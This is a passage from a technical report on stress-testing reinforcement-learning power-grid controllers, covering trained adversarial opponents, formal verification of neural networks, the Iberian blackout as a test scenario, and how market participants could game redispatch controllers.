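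KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the repaired program never lost to the original opponent. But when they continued training that opponent against the repaired program, the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. A tester who ran only the original opponent would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

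They then tried nine rounds of alternating training. After each round, the program learned to beat the latest opponent over 95% of the time, and the final version also beat all the earlier opponents. But a new opponent that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final version, even though training the opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. It won with another variation on the ring. Humans found the variations equally easy to defend against, but the program's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

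A grid controller could prove easier to repair than a Go program because its opponent has fewer options. A grid opponent might have ten lines to target and 17 attacks, while a Go opponent can play on almost any free point at every turn. A very large search budget also cut the Go program's losses to the last of the nine opponents from 90% to 42%. A grid controller might likewise improve if it simulated more candidate actions before each decision, within its time limit. None of this has been shown for the repaired KAIST controller, but a retest would take little computation compared with the original training.

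For the retest, the tester freezes the repaired controller and trains several new opponents against it. Some should start from the old opponent, because this quickly finds variations on known attacks. Others should start from scratch with different random seeds, because they may find new attacks. One opponent's failure is weak evidence of robustness. In the Go experiments, three of the intermediate versions seemed to resist their own opponents, but the final opponent beat them all, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training. The tester should therefore fix a computing budget in advance and report how much of it the best opponent needed to cause a blackout. If none succeeds, the report should give a result that others can check, such as "no opponent succeeded within 1,000 processor-hours", rather than say that the controller is robust.

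All old opponents should also stay in the test, because a repair to the controller can reopen an earlier weakness. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) does a similar cross-check for input errors. It trains voltage controllers against one of two types of attack and tests them on both.

### What has changed since 2025

Recent work has tested controllers on larger grids with more simultaneous outages. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses a version of the 118-bus grid that approximates a possible French system around 2035, with more wind and solar power. The opponent in its tests can disconnect up to three lines in one step, one in each of three areas, which goes beyond the N-1 rule. Each run covered a week, or 2,017 steps.

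On the 118-bus grid with an opponent, a controller trained with plain PPO survived an average of 113 steps. The paper's proposed controller, which uses a neural network to predict the overload risk of each action, survived 435. An adaptation of the winning entry from the 2023 L2RPN competition survived 718, or about two and a half days. These averages come from only five scenarios. Without an opponent, the proposed controller had survived all 2,017 steps on the 14-bus grid and 1,774 on the 36-substation grid. The drop on the 118-bus grid can't be attributed to the opponent alone, because the grid and the generation mix changed too. Repeating the 118-bus test without the opponent would isolate the opponent's effect.

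*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* compared training with and without an opponent that causes outages, running each set-up five times. Controllers trained with the opponent earned lower rewards during training but varied less from run to run. The paper suggests that these policies are more robust. Similar results across five runs show that the training is repeatable, but the resulting controllers could all share the same weakness. Checking for such a weakness would require a test against a stronger or unfamiliar opponent.

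These studies made the tests harder but did not train a new opponent against each finished controller, so the gap that Pan and colleagues left in 2021 remains. Van der Sar and colleagues also point out that the Grid2Op test cases differ considerably from real grids, a problem that a stronger opponent does not solve.

### New equipment, changing demand and poor load information

The same method works for changes other than outages. The tester replaces the list of lines with a list of possible changes and limits their size, speed and frequency. The opponent then chooses what to change, where and when. As with outages, it's best to try random choices and a sweep before training an opponent.

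New equipment can stop a controller from working at all. A network built for 59 line measurements has no input for a sixtieth. The 2023 competition winner that did best in the tests by Dogoulis and Cordy depends on a list of actions prepared for one grid, and using it on another would mean generating a new list at great computational cost. If the developers have to rebuild the controller, they have to repeat the earlier tests as well. If it can run unchanged, the tester can freeze it and run the same scenarios with and without the new line or solar park, taking the candidates from the grid company's construction plans. (A later section covers transfer to an unseen grid with a shield.)

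Demand can also move outside the range seen in training. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, provide a simple way to test this. In their simulator, a multiplier S, which varies over time around 1, scales demand up and down. For the stress test they replaced it with

S′ = 1 + 1.4(S − 1),

so that demand 10% above its usual level became 14% above. They chose the factor of 1.4 on separate scenarios before running the comparison, which prevented them from picking the value that gave the most striking result. The test makes existing swings larger but does not move demand from one region to another. An opponent could do that by shifting demand towards the end of a heavily loaded line while keeping the total constant.

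The same experiment shows how to test controllers with poor load information. The researchers froze five controllers that had trained with the true load, then gave each one the true load, an uncorrected forecast, or a forecast corrected with noisy measurements. The simulated grid always followed the true load, so any difference in results came from the information the controllers received. Under normal demand, all 75 runs reached the limit of 3,000 steps, about ten days, but the average number of steps with a line above 80% of its limit rose from 34 with the true load to 45 with the corrected forecast and 58 with the uncorrected one.

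Under the larger swings, 49 of 50 runs reached the limit with the true load, 48 with the corrected forecast and 45 with the uncorrected forecast. Forecast error did not cause the one failure with the true load. The 50 runs are less informative than 50 independent runs would be, because they combine five controllers with only ten demand patterns. All five failures with the uncorrected forecast could have come from a single pattern. Hu and colleagues therefore averaged over the controllers before testing for significance, and found that correcting the forecast raised the reward in nine of the ten patterns.

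Testing with perfect information also helps locate faults. A simple rule that matched generation to the true load survived 2,106 steps on average in the same simulator. With a second rule that kept the storage device about half full, the controller survived all 3,000 steps. The original rule's failures therefore came from how it used storage.

The sudden loss of a large load, such as a factory or data centre, needs a separate test. If a site drawing 300 MW disconnects, the grid has 300 MW too much generation, frequency rises, and nearby voltages tend to rise too. The tester can remove each large load in turn, first alone and then together with a line outage. Because the L2RPN simulator handles balancing and voltage itself, a test there shows only whether the new flows overload any lines, not whether frequency and voltage stay within limits in the first few seconds.

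### The Iberian blackout as a test scenario

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In its briefing on the expert panel's final report, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, called it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists several interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators that reduced output or disconnected. Most of the tests described so far concern overloaded lines, so they would have missed this kind of failure.

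The table compares the timing of the blackout, as reported in POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, with what a simulator that calculates power flows every five minutes can reproduce.

| Time | Event | In a five-minute power-flow simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates at 0.63 and then 0.2 cycles per second | Cannot be represented |
| Before 12:32 | Operators cut exports and reconnect lines to damp the oscillations, and voltages rise | Possible with alternating-current power flows |
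| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power | Possible if the model links the plants' reactive power to their output |
| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | 355, 727 and 928 MW of generation disconnect in turn | Possible as scripted losses |
| 12:33:19–12:33:21 | Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe and the alternating-current links to France trip | Cannot be represented |

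The events from 12:32:00 onwards took 81 seconds, so a topology controller that acts every five minutes could have done nothing useful in that time. Testers can instead examine the half hour before, when the operators' remedies for the oscillations raised voltages. One of those remedies, reconnecting lines, is also a standard action for a learned controller, and a reward based on spare line capacity would encourage it.

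The scenario starts shortly after noon with high solar output, about 5,000 MW of exports and voltages near the top of their permitted band. The tester reduces the exports and lets the controller choose the topology for the next six steps. The score is the highest voltage at any bus, compared with the highest voltage if the controller does nothing. The controller fails if its switching raises voltages that were already high, even if every line is well below its thermal limit.

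Extending the scenario into the collapse requires a more detailed model. Many of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant that cuts its output by 500 MW also absorbs about 100 megavars less reactive power, which raises the voltage. A simulator in which every generator holds its voltage steady would leave out this effect.

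The test should also disconnect each plant when its local voltage passes a threshold, so that one disconnection can cause the next. If the script removes 355 MW at 12:32:57 whatever happens, a controller that kept the voltage down still loses that generation. The thresholds are uncertain. According to Infobae's *Europa revela las causas del apagón* (2026), many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit, and the investigators lacked information on their trip settings. The tester should therefore try a range of thresholds, and an opponent could search for the combination that turns a small rise in voltage into a collapse.

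Simulators based on direct-current power flow, such as the one used by Hu and colleagues, cannot reproduce even the first part, because they leave out voltage magnitude and reactive power. Reproducing the oscillations and the loss of synchronism requires a dynamic simulator, which tracks generators and power electronics over fractions of a second but is too slow for the millions of runs needed to train an opponent. A practical compromise is to search for dangerous states with the faster simulator and rerun the worst few hundred in the dynamic one. This can still miss cases that look harmless in the faster simulator, so the dynamic runs should also include some randomly chosen states.

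## Worst-case search and proof over the controller's inputs

A learned controller can fail even when every line is in service, because of an unusual combination of demands or a small error in its measurements. To check for such failures, the tester sets a range for each input, such as 60% to 100% of maximum for every load, and asks how bad the outcome can be within those ranges.

### Lower and upper bounds

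Let v(x) be the harm that results when the controller receives input x, such as the megawatts by which a line exceeds its limit, and let v* be the largest value of v(x) over the whole input range. A search tries some of the inputs and gives a lower bound on v*. If the worst input it finds overloads a line by 40 MW, v* is at least 40 MW. A proof covers every input in the range by calculation and gives an upper bound, for example that v* is at most 70 MW.

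Suppose the operator tolerates up to 50 MW. Bounds of 40 and 70 MW don't settle whether the controller passes. It fails if a longer search finds an input that causes 55 MW, and it passes if a better proof lowers the upper bound to 48 MW. The trained opponents of the previous section give only lower bounds. Neither kind of bound gives the probability that the bad input would occur.

The tester also has to specify whether the input range represents operating conditions or measurement error. Different operating conditions change the grid along with the input, whereas measurement error gives the controller slightly wrong numbers without changing the grid.

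### A search within 5% of the measurements

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, searched in simulation for harmful measurement errors. Their main task was voltage regulation, in which a controller sets the active and reactive power of generators and storage. They trained two controllers with reinforcement learning, one using PPO and the other A2C, and compared them with a controller that plans ahead using a simplified model of the grid. The reward deducts penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, so values closer to zero are better.

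The search needs only the controller's inputs and outputs. It varies each measurement slightly, observes how the controller's action responds, and shifts the measurements in the direction that moves the action furthest from the original. It repeats this while keeping the total change within 5% on a normalised scale. The table shows the average rewards on the 39-bus grid over 200 samples, and includes random errors of the same size for comparison.

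| Controller | No errors | Random errors | Searched errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Without errors, the A2C controller performed as well as the model-based one. With errors found by search, it lost 6.79 points, while the model-based controller lost 1.03. Testing with only random errors would have put the A2C controller's loss at 0.80 points. The PPO controller did better with random errors than with none. This is unlikely to be due to chance if the 200 samples were independent, and the paper gives no other explanation.

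Even the last column understates the worst case, because it averages over samples. The PPO controller's penalty there has a mean of 15.44 and a standard deviation of 12.5, so at least one sample must have had a penalty of at least (15.44² + 12.5²)/15.44, or about 25.6, by the same reasoning as for the 14-bus survival times in the first section. The model-based controller's small loss is also only a lower bound on its worst case, because a search designed around its optimiser might find worse errors.

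The reward mixes several penalties, so it doesn't show what happened to the grid. A second test on a 6-bus grid is easier to interpret. The search looked for errors that would bring one chosen line to its limit, and the PPO controller responded to them by charging a battery at peak demand. The line was overloaded for more than eight hours of a 24-hour test.

Chen and colleagues also tested a topology controller in the L2RPN simulator, where input errors found by search cut its average survival from 17.9 steps to 4.9. But the controller lasted only an hour and a half even without these errors, which makes it too weak for anyone to deploy, so we can infer little from this result about the strong competition entries.

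The "5%" limit can also be read in two ways. The paper's search procedure limits the change to each measurement separately, but its discussion of the results refers to the overall distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Two testers could therefore both report "5%" after running very different tests. With 100 measurements, changing each by 0.05 gives an overall distance of 0.5, ten times what an overall limit of 0.05 would allow.

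### How a proof works on a small network

A proof requires the controller's internal parameters, so a supplier who withholds them rules it out. Most of the published proofs concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Two units are enough to show the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1.

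Suppose that f must never exceed 0.8. Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, tracks the range of possible values through the network one operation at a time. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference is greatest if the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. This is above 0.8, so the method can't prove that the limit holds.

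The bound is loose because no single x produces both extremes. The first unit outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the second outputs 0.5 at that point. f(x) equals x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for larger x, so the exact maximum is 0.5.

An exact method has to keep both units tied to the same x. For a unit with input a and output z, where a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, mixed-integer encoding adds a switch t that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

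z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a − l(1 − t), z ≤ ut.

If t = 1, the constraints force a ≥ 0 and z = a. If t = 0, they force a ≤ 0 and z = 0. The four constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, as *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) describes.

In the example, the first unit's input is never negative, so it needs no switch. The second unit needs one, t, which gives two cases. With t = 0, x is at most 0.5 and f = x, so f is at most 0.5. With t = 1, x is at least 0.5 and f = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The maximum of f is therefore 0.5, which proves that f stays below the limit of 0.8 for every input in the range.

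Interval arithmetic could also prove the limit if the tester split the range into pieces. On 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1, it gives upper bounds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Splitting works for one input but is impractical for a controller that receives 99 loads, because halving the range of each load gives 2⁹⁹ pieces, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

The exact method can run into the same kind of growth, because every switch doubles the number of cases. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. They let the switches take fractional values, which turns a large group of cases into one easy linear problem whose answer is an upper bound for the whole group. If that bound is below the worst case already found, they discard the group. Interval arithmetic still helps, because it supplies l and u for each unit, and tighter values let the solver discard more groups.

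### Guarantees for power-system networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied this encoding to power systems, for the first time as far as they knew. Their networks classified grid states as safe or unsafe, mostly by the N-1 rule, and did not control the grid. On a 14-bus grid, the network classified 99.8% of test cases correctly, although labelling every case unsafe would have scored 99.0%. The exact method then found a safe state that the network labelled correctly, but when each input changed by 0.5% of its range, the network labelled the new state unsafe even though it was still safe. This false alarm showed that the network had misplaced part of the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

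Such cases are useful for retraining. On a 9-bus grid, adding 1,152 of them to the training data lowered the network's error rate on ordinary test cases from 2.2% to 0.5%.

A property proved for a network does not necessarily hold for the grid. If the network wrongly labels a state as safe, the method may well prove that all nearby states get the same label, which only confirms that the error is widespread. The tester therefore needs an independent calculation of which states are safe.

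The input range should also exclude inputs that can't occur. On a 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated how far generator output could rise from zero before the neural network labelled any state safe. They got 59.4% of the generators' range, while the true value was 66.2%. When they required generation to match demand, the figure rose to 65.2%, so most of the apparent error came from impossible states.

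The next step was to test networks that choose actions. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to imitate an optimiser that finds the cheapest generator outputs for a given demand. They let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, drew 100,000 samples from this range for training and testing, and then used the exact method to find the worst violation anywhere in the range. The table gives the line-limit violations in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks for each grid.

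| Grid | Average over test samples | Worst among all samples | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57-bus | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162-bus | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300-bus | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the exact worst-case overload is almost 33 times the largest found in 100,000 samples. On the 57-bus grid, the method certified that no input in the range could overload a line. A tester with only the samples would have seen small overloads on the 118-bus grid and none on the 57-bus grid, and would not have known how much the two grids' worst cases differed.

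The worst cases lay at the edges of the input range, where random samples of many loads rarely fall. If 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60% and 100% of their maximum, the highs and lows mostly cancel, and total demand almost always stays between about 76% and 84% of its maximum. The samples contain almost no cases where demand is high everywhere, so the network has little chance to learn them and the test is unlikely to reveal the problem.

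Errors also accumulated around the balancing generator, the only one the network did not set, which made up the difference between total generation and demand. This generator had the worst violation of generator limits in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 the worst line overload was on a line connected directly to it. A tester can therefore start a quick search with extreme demands and the equipment around the balancing generator.

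A shortcut weakens the claim that these results are exact. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of units that were always on or always off in the samples, which removed the switches for 56.5% of the units on average. But an input outside the samples could change the state of such a unit, and the calculation then doesn't represent the network correctly. The true worst case could be higher, and the 57-bus certificate has the same gap. A tester can close it by fixing only units whose calculated bounds show that they can't change state anywhere in the range.

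The paper also suggests improving poor worst cases by training on a wider range than the controller will face in use. With the same networks for three of the grids, narrowing the permitted demand to between 68% and 92% cut every worst-case measure to below 20% of its original value. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) instead built the equations of the dispatch problem into training, which reduced the guaranteed worst-case violations compared with conventional networks.

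### Later work on larger grids

Later researchers extended these methods to more realistic physics and larger grids. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) covered networks that approximate alternating-current power flow. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) adapted verification software that runs on graphics processors. Because this software works on neural networks, the paper expresses the property to be checked as extra network layers. For instance, the smaller of two outputs p and q equals p − ReLU(p − q), so three ReLU units can find the smallest of four outputs, such as the least spare capacity on four lines.

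*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) examines networks that imitate dispatch optimisers, and how much more their solutions could cost than the optimisers' own. It covers grids of 57 to 1,354 buses, with up to six hours allowed for each verification problem. This comparison is harder than checking limits because the calculation must include the optimiser as well as the network. Venzke and colleagues needed about 26 minutes on average for this kind of comparison on the 118-bus grid, and couldn't finish it within three hours on the two larger ones.

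*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which the worst case was often orders of magnitude worse than the average. A network could average within 1% of the optimal cost and still be far from it on some inputs.

More recent work uses the proof during training as well as afterwards. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) calculates an upper bound on the violations with linear bound propagation, which bounds each unit's output by linear functions of the inputs. This usually gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic and takes much less computation than the exact method. Training then penalises a high bound as well as ordinary errors. On grids of up to 793 buses, the method reduced worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude with little loss of accuracy. Some violations remained,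 so a tester would still have to compare the final bound with the operator's limit.

### Searching for bad line-switching decisions

The networks above mostly choose generator outputs. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, tested networks that choose which lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. A line without power can't start a fire, but switching off too many lines leaves customers without electricity. The ideal plan maximises

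(1 − α) × (share of demand served) − α × (share of wildfire risk on lines in service),

where the operator sets α between 0 and 1 according to the importance of avoiding fires. Finding the best plan for a 118-bus grid takes more than 15 hours, and operators have less than a day to decide. The network imitates the optimiser and gives an answer almost immediately.

A bad switching plan doesn't translate directly into lost load, because the control room can still redispatch generators. The test therefore has two levels:

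max over inputs of (min over redispatch of load shed).

The outer problem picks the inputs that lead the network to switch lines badly, and the inner problem finds the redispatch that limits the damage. Without the inner problem, the test would attribute load shedding to the network even when any competent operator could avoid it. In the experiments, the outer problem could move demand up or down by 25% and choose line risks and α between 0.25 and 0.75.

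Solving both levels exactly is too hard, so Chevalier and colleagues simplified the problem in two steps. They first replaced the alternating-current equations in the inner problem with looser constraints, which allow every physically possible flow and some impossible ones. With these extra options, the simulated control room sheds no more load than a real one would.

The second step uses duality. A minimisation problem of this type has a companion maximisation problem, the dual, and every valid solution of the dual has a value no higher than the original minimum. Replacing the inner minimisation with its dual leaves two maximisations, which combine into one. A standard solver can then search for a bad set of inputs. It may stop at a local maximum, but the value of any valid solution it finds is still a lower bound on the worst load shedding.

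The network outputs a probability for each line, and in use a line stays in service if its probability is at least 0.5. This sudden jump gives the solver no slope to follow, so the search treats a line with a probability of 0.4 as partly in service. Afterwards, the researchers set each line fully on or off and recalculated the load shedding with the full alternating-current equations. This changed the result substantially for some networks, including the smallest one on the 118-bus grid, where the figure rose from 10.45 to 28.18.

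They trained four networks for each of three grids, with 32 to 2,048 units in each of two hidden layers. The largest had almost 10 million parameters. Each cell in the table gives the load shedding found by the search, followed by the highest load shedding among 100 random samples.

| Grid | 32 units per layer | 128 units | 512 units | 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 2.89 / 1.99 | 2.59 / 1.72 | 2.97 / 1.90 | 2.35 / 2.05 |
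| 24-bus | 20.79 / 5.78 | 20.44 / 6.37 | 20.79 / 6.80 | 18.97 / 7.30 |
| 118-bus | 28.18 / 23.07 | 35.77 / 28.88 | 39.13 / 27.21 | 38.68 / 27.22 |

The paper states no unit. If one unit is 100 MW, as is usual for these test grids, the highest figure is 3,913 MW, or about three-quarters of the maximum demand this test allows on the 118-bus grid.

The search beat random sampling in all 12 cases, by margins ranging from 15% to a factor of 3.6. Each search took from about 1 to 31 seconds. Recalculating the load shedding for a single case is typically about 100 times faster than a search, so 100 random samples are a reasonably fair comparison in computing time. But on the 118-bus grid, the researchers discarded and redrew samples for which the solver failed. Some of these failures came from networks that had switched off many lines, so the discarded samples might have included some of the worst.

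Larger neural networks did not make the controllers safer. On the 118-bus grid, the search found more load shedding with each of the three larger networks than with the smallest. Size made no consistent difference on the other two grids.

In the inputs that caused the most load shedding for the largest network on the 14-bus grid, the search had set most active power demands to their upper limits, as expected, but most reactive power demands to their lower limits. High reactive demand usually makes load shedding more likely. According to the paper, low reactive demand may have led the network to switch off more lines because it had learned that the remaining lines could then still serve customers. An engineer writing stress scenarios by hand would probably have raised both kinds of demand and missed this combination.

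### Why a lower bound can condemn a controller but not clear it

Suppose the operator limits load shedding on the 118-bus grid to 30, in the table's units. The network with 512 units per layer would fail. With the lines switched on or off as that network chose, the researchers solved the redispatch under the looser constraints, and even the best response shed 38.74. No real redispatch could shed less for those inputs, so the network would still fail whatever further testing showed.

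The network with 32 units per layer reached 28.18, below the limit of 30, but this doesn't show that it passes, because the search may have stopped at a local peak and other inputs might cause shedding of 29 or 45. The shedding calculated for the inputs it found is fairly precise, since the looser and the full equations agree to within about 3% in all 12 cases. To clear the network, the tester needs an upper bound below 30, and Chevalier and colleagues leave upper bounds to future work.

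Failing the limit doesn't show that training was at fault, either, because even the ideal plan might shed a lot of load when demand is 25% above normal and α is high. The tester can check this by running the optimiser on the worst inputs found. It takes more than 15 hours, which is too long for daily operation but acceptable for a single test case. If the optimiser sheds 35 where the network sheds 39, most of the problem lies in the conditions or the choice of α, but if the optimiser sheds only 10, the network's plan is the main problem.

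### The smallest load change that no dispatch can meet

It also helps to know when no controller could have succeeded. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) looked for the smallest change in demand that leaves no way to run the generators within the grid's limits. They measured its size as the sum of the squared changes across all loads.

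By this measure, a change spread over many loads can be smaller than a change at one. Suppose a generator has 50 MW to spare and supplies two loads. Raising one load by 50 MW uses up the margin and has a squared size of 2,500, while raising both by 25 MW uses up the same margin with a squared size of 1,250. On the 57-bus grid, the smallest harmful change raised or lowered many loads slightly, so a test that changed one load at a time would have missed it.

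Because the aim is now to find a minimum, any harmful change that the search finds gives an upper bound, and proof must supply the lower bound. For the lower bound, Chevalier and Wheeler use a simple rule that adjusts the generators in proportion to the change in demand. They calculate the smallest change that would push any line or generator to its limit under this rule, then choose the version of the rule that makes this change as large as possible. Every smaller change has a workable dispatch because the rule provides one, even if operators never use the rule.

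On six of the seven grids, with 5 to 60 buses, the two bounds on the squared size of the smallest harmful change agreed to within 1% in less than half a second. On the 118-bus grid, the smallest harmful change found had a squared size of 0.580, but the proof ruled out only harmful changes below 0.409. On the 14-bus grid, a general-purpose solver found the correct answer, 0.178, but its own lower bound was still zero after an hour, so the second calculation was needed to confirm the answer.

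A tester can use the lower bound to judge whether a failure was the controller's fault. If a dispatch controller fails after a change smaller than the bound, a workable dispatch existed and the controller did not find it. If the change was larger, the failure may have been unavoidable. However, the calculation assumes generators can move freely within their limits, and a real generator might be too slow to reach the workable dispatch in time.

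### Scale, physics and long sequences

Exact proofs have covered only fairly small networks. Venzke and colleagues used networks with 150 hidden units and 80% of the weights set to zero to make verification easier. In the earlier work on the 162-bus grid, the solver took 22 seconds for a similarly thinned-out network of 400 units but found no answer within 50 minutes for the full version. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) likewise uses formal verification for small systems but only sampled tests for medium-sized ones. Chevalier and Wheeler don't expect their method to scale well to grids with many thousands of buses.

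The physics is often simplified too. The exact results for dispatch networks and the smallest-load-change results use direct-current power flow, so they can't rule out the kind of overvoltage that caused the Iberian blackout. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* uses alternating-current equations, but leaves to future work guaranteed bounds on quantities that have to be reconstructed by solving the power flow.

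Most of these proofs also assume a fixed topology. If a line goes out of service, the flows change and the tester has to repeat the calculation. This is feasible for single outages. Venzke and colleagues report an average of 1.4 minutes to solve a case, so testing the loss of each of the 186 lines in the 118-bus grid would take a little over four hours. Repeating the calculation for every topology that a switching controller could create isn't feasible.

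The hardest problem is extending the proofs described so far, which all concern single decisions, to sequences of decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and each one affects the next. The tester could calculate the range of possible states after one step and use it as the input range for the next, but the errors compound. If each step widened the calculated range by an extra 10%, it would be about 800 billion times too wide after a day. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* leaves even limits that link successive steps, such as how fast a generator can change its output, to future work.

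Control theory can avoid this problem with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a proof shows that the controller lowers this number at every step from every state in a region, the system settles down however long it runs, and the tester doesn't have to follow each sequence. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* looks for such functions in systems whose next state is a linear function of the present one within each of several regions. A transmission grid with alternating-current flows, changing weather and line outages doesn't fit that description. A proof for the network alone would also leave out the expert rules and simulation in the strongest L2RPN entries. Testers still have to rely on searches to test such a controller over a month of operation.

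## Testing whether market participants can game the controller

The opponents described so far earn their reward by making the controller fail. A market participant earns money, and sometimes it earns more when the controller responds badly. Accidental outages, such as those caused by lightning, happen regardless of how the controller responds. A saboteur reacts to the controller but accepts a loss to do damage. A participant who games the controller changes its behaviour to profit from the controller's response, harms the grid as a side effect, and may not break any rule.

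Gaming needs its own test because an opponent trained to cause blackouts may find attacks that no company would pay for, and miss a strategy that earns a company €2,000 an hour while slightly overloading one line every afternoon. Market participants also tend to repeat profitable strategies, so records from before deployment are a poor guide to how often gaming will happen.

### Earning money by not producing

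In many electricity markets, trading does not account for limits on individual lines, so the grid operator corrects the result afterwards through redispatch. Power plants can earn money from both the market and the correction. In increase-decrease (inc-dec) gaming, a plant bids in the market to worsen a bottleneck and then profits from relieving it.

Suppose a windy region is connected to the nearest cities by a single line that can carry 300 MW. The region uses 100 MW itself and its generators have sold 500 MW, so 400 MW would flow over the line and the operator has to cut 100 MW of generation. Another plant in the region costs €60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. The market price is €50, so if its owner bid honestly, the plant would stay off and earn nothing.

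Instead, the plant sells 100 MW at €50 per MWh. The planned flow rises to 500 MW, and the operator has to cut 200 MW. A generator that the operator turns down keeps its market revenue and saves its fuel, so it can afford to pay something back. The wind farms save no fuel, so they offer nothing. The plant offers to pay back €30 per MWh, and the operator accepts because this is the best offer. The plant earns 50 − 30 = €20 per MWh, or €2,000 an hour, without producing anything.

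The operator must also replace the missing power on the other side of the line, at a price of, say, €70 per MWh. The extra 100 MW of redispatch therefore costs the operator 100 × (70 − 30) = €4,000 an hour. Half of this is the plant's profit, and the other half is the replacement generator's mark-up over the market price. If the operator could cut only 150 MW at short notice, the line would also be overloaded.

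The plant risks having to produce at a loss of €10 per MWh if the operator doesn't turn it down. If the probability of being turned down is p, the expected profit per MWh is 20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10, which is positive when p is above one third. A learned controller that regularly turns down the same plant raises p and makes the gaming less risky.

A large number of competitors does not rule out gaming. Wolgast and Nieße (2023) note in *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that participants can profit from behaviour that harms the grid even if they lack market power, which is the ability to raise prices above the competitive level.

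### Setting up the test

The tester first has to distinguish gaming from ordinary trading. A battery owner who buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive is also responding to incentives, but often helps the grid. It is useful to define an economic attack as a strategy that raises the participant's expected profit, makes the state of the grid worse, and works repeatedly. A strategy that meets only the first condition is ordinary trading, and one that harms the grid at a loss to the participant belongs in the tests for sabotage.

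To search for such strategies, the tester freezes the controller and replaces one participant with a learning agent. The agent controls that participant's equipment, receives only the information the participant would have, and is rewarded with its profit. If φ stands for the agent's policy, θ for the controller's parameters and P for the participant's total profit, training looks for

max over φ of the expected value of P(φ, θ), with θ fixed.

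This formula doesn't include harm to the grid, so the tester measures it afterwards. The tester runs the same weeks twice, once with the trained agent and once with the participant behaving normally, and compares profits, overloads and voltage violations. These weeks must not be among those used for training.

The tester can define "normal" for a factory or a group of heat pumps from their recorded consumption, but normal bids are harder to define. The tester could assume that every plant bids its actual costs, but a plant may have legitimate reasons to bid more, such as the cost of starting up. The tester should state the assumption, because a different baseline changes the measured harm.

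When the controller replaces an optimiser, running the test on the optimiser also helps. The agent has to train separately against each, because a strategy that exploits one may fail against the other. The table shows invented results, in violations per week.

| Who dispatches the grid | Participant behaves normally | Participant games |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 3 | 40 |
| Learned controller | 4 | 400 |

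Here gaming adds 37 violations under the optimiser and 396 under the learned controller, so most of the problem comes from the controller. If gaming added about 40 in both cases, a better controller would not help, and the market's rules would have to change.

### Causing a voltage problem and selling the solution

Wolgast and Nieße describe a 2021 experiment in which a learning agent found a way to game a simulated market for reactive power. To make a profit, it learned to use controllable loads to raise the demand for reactive power, which its own generators then supplied.

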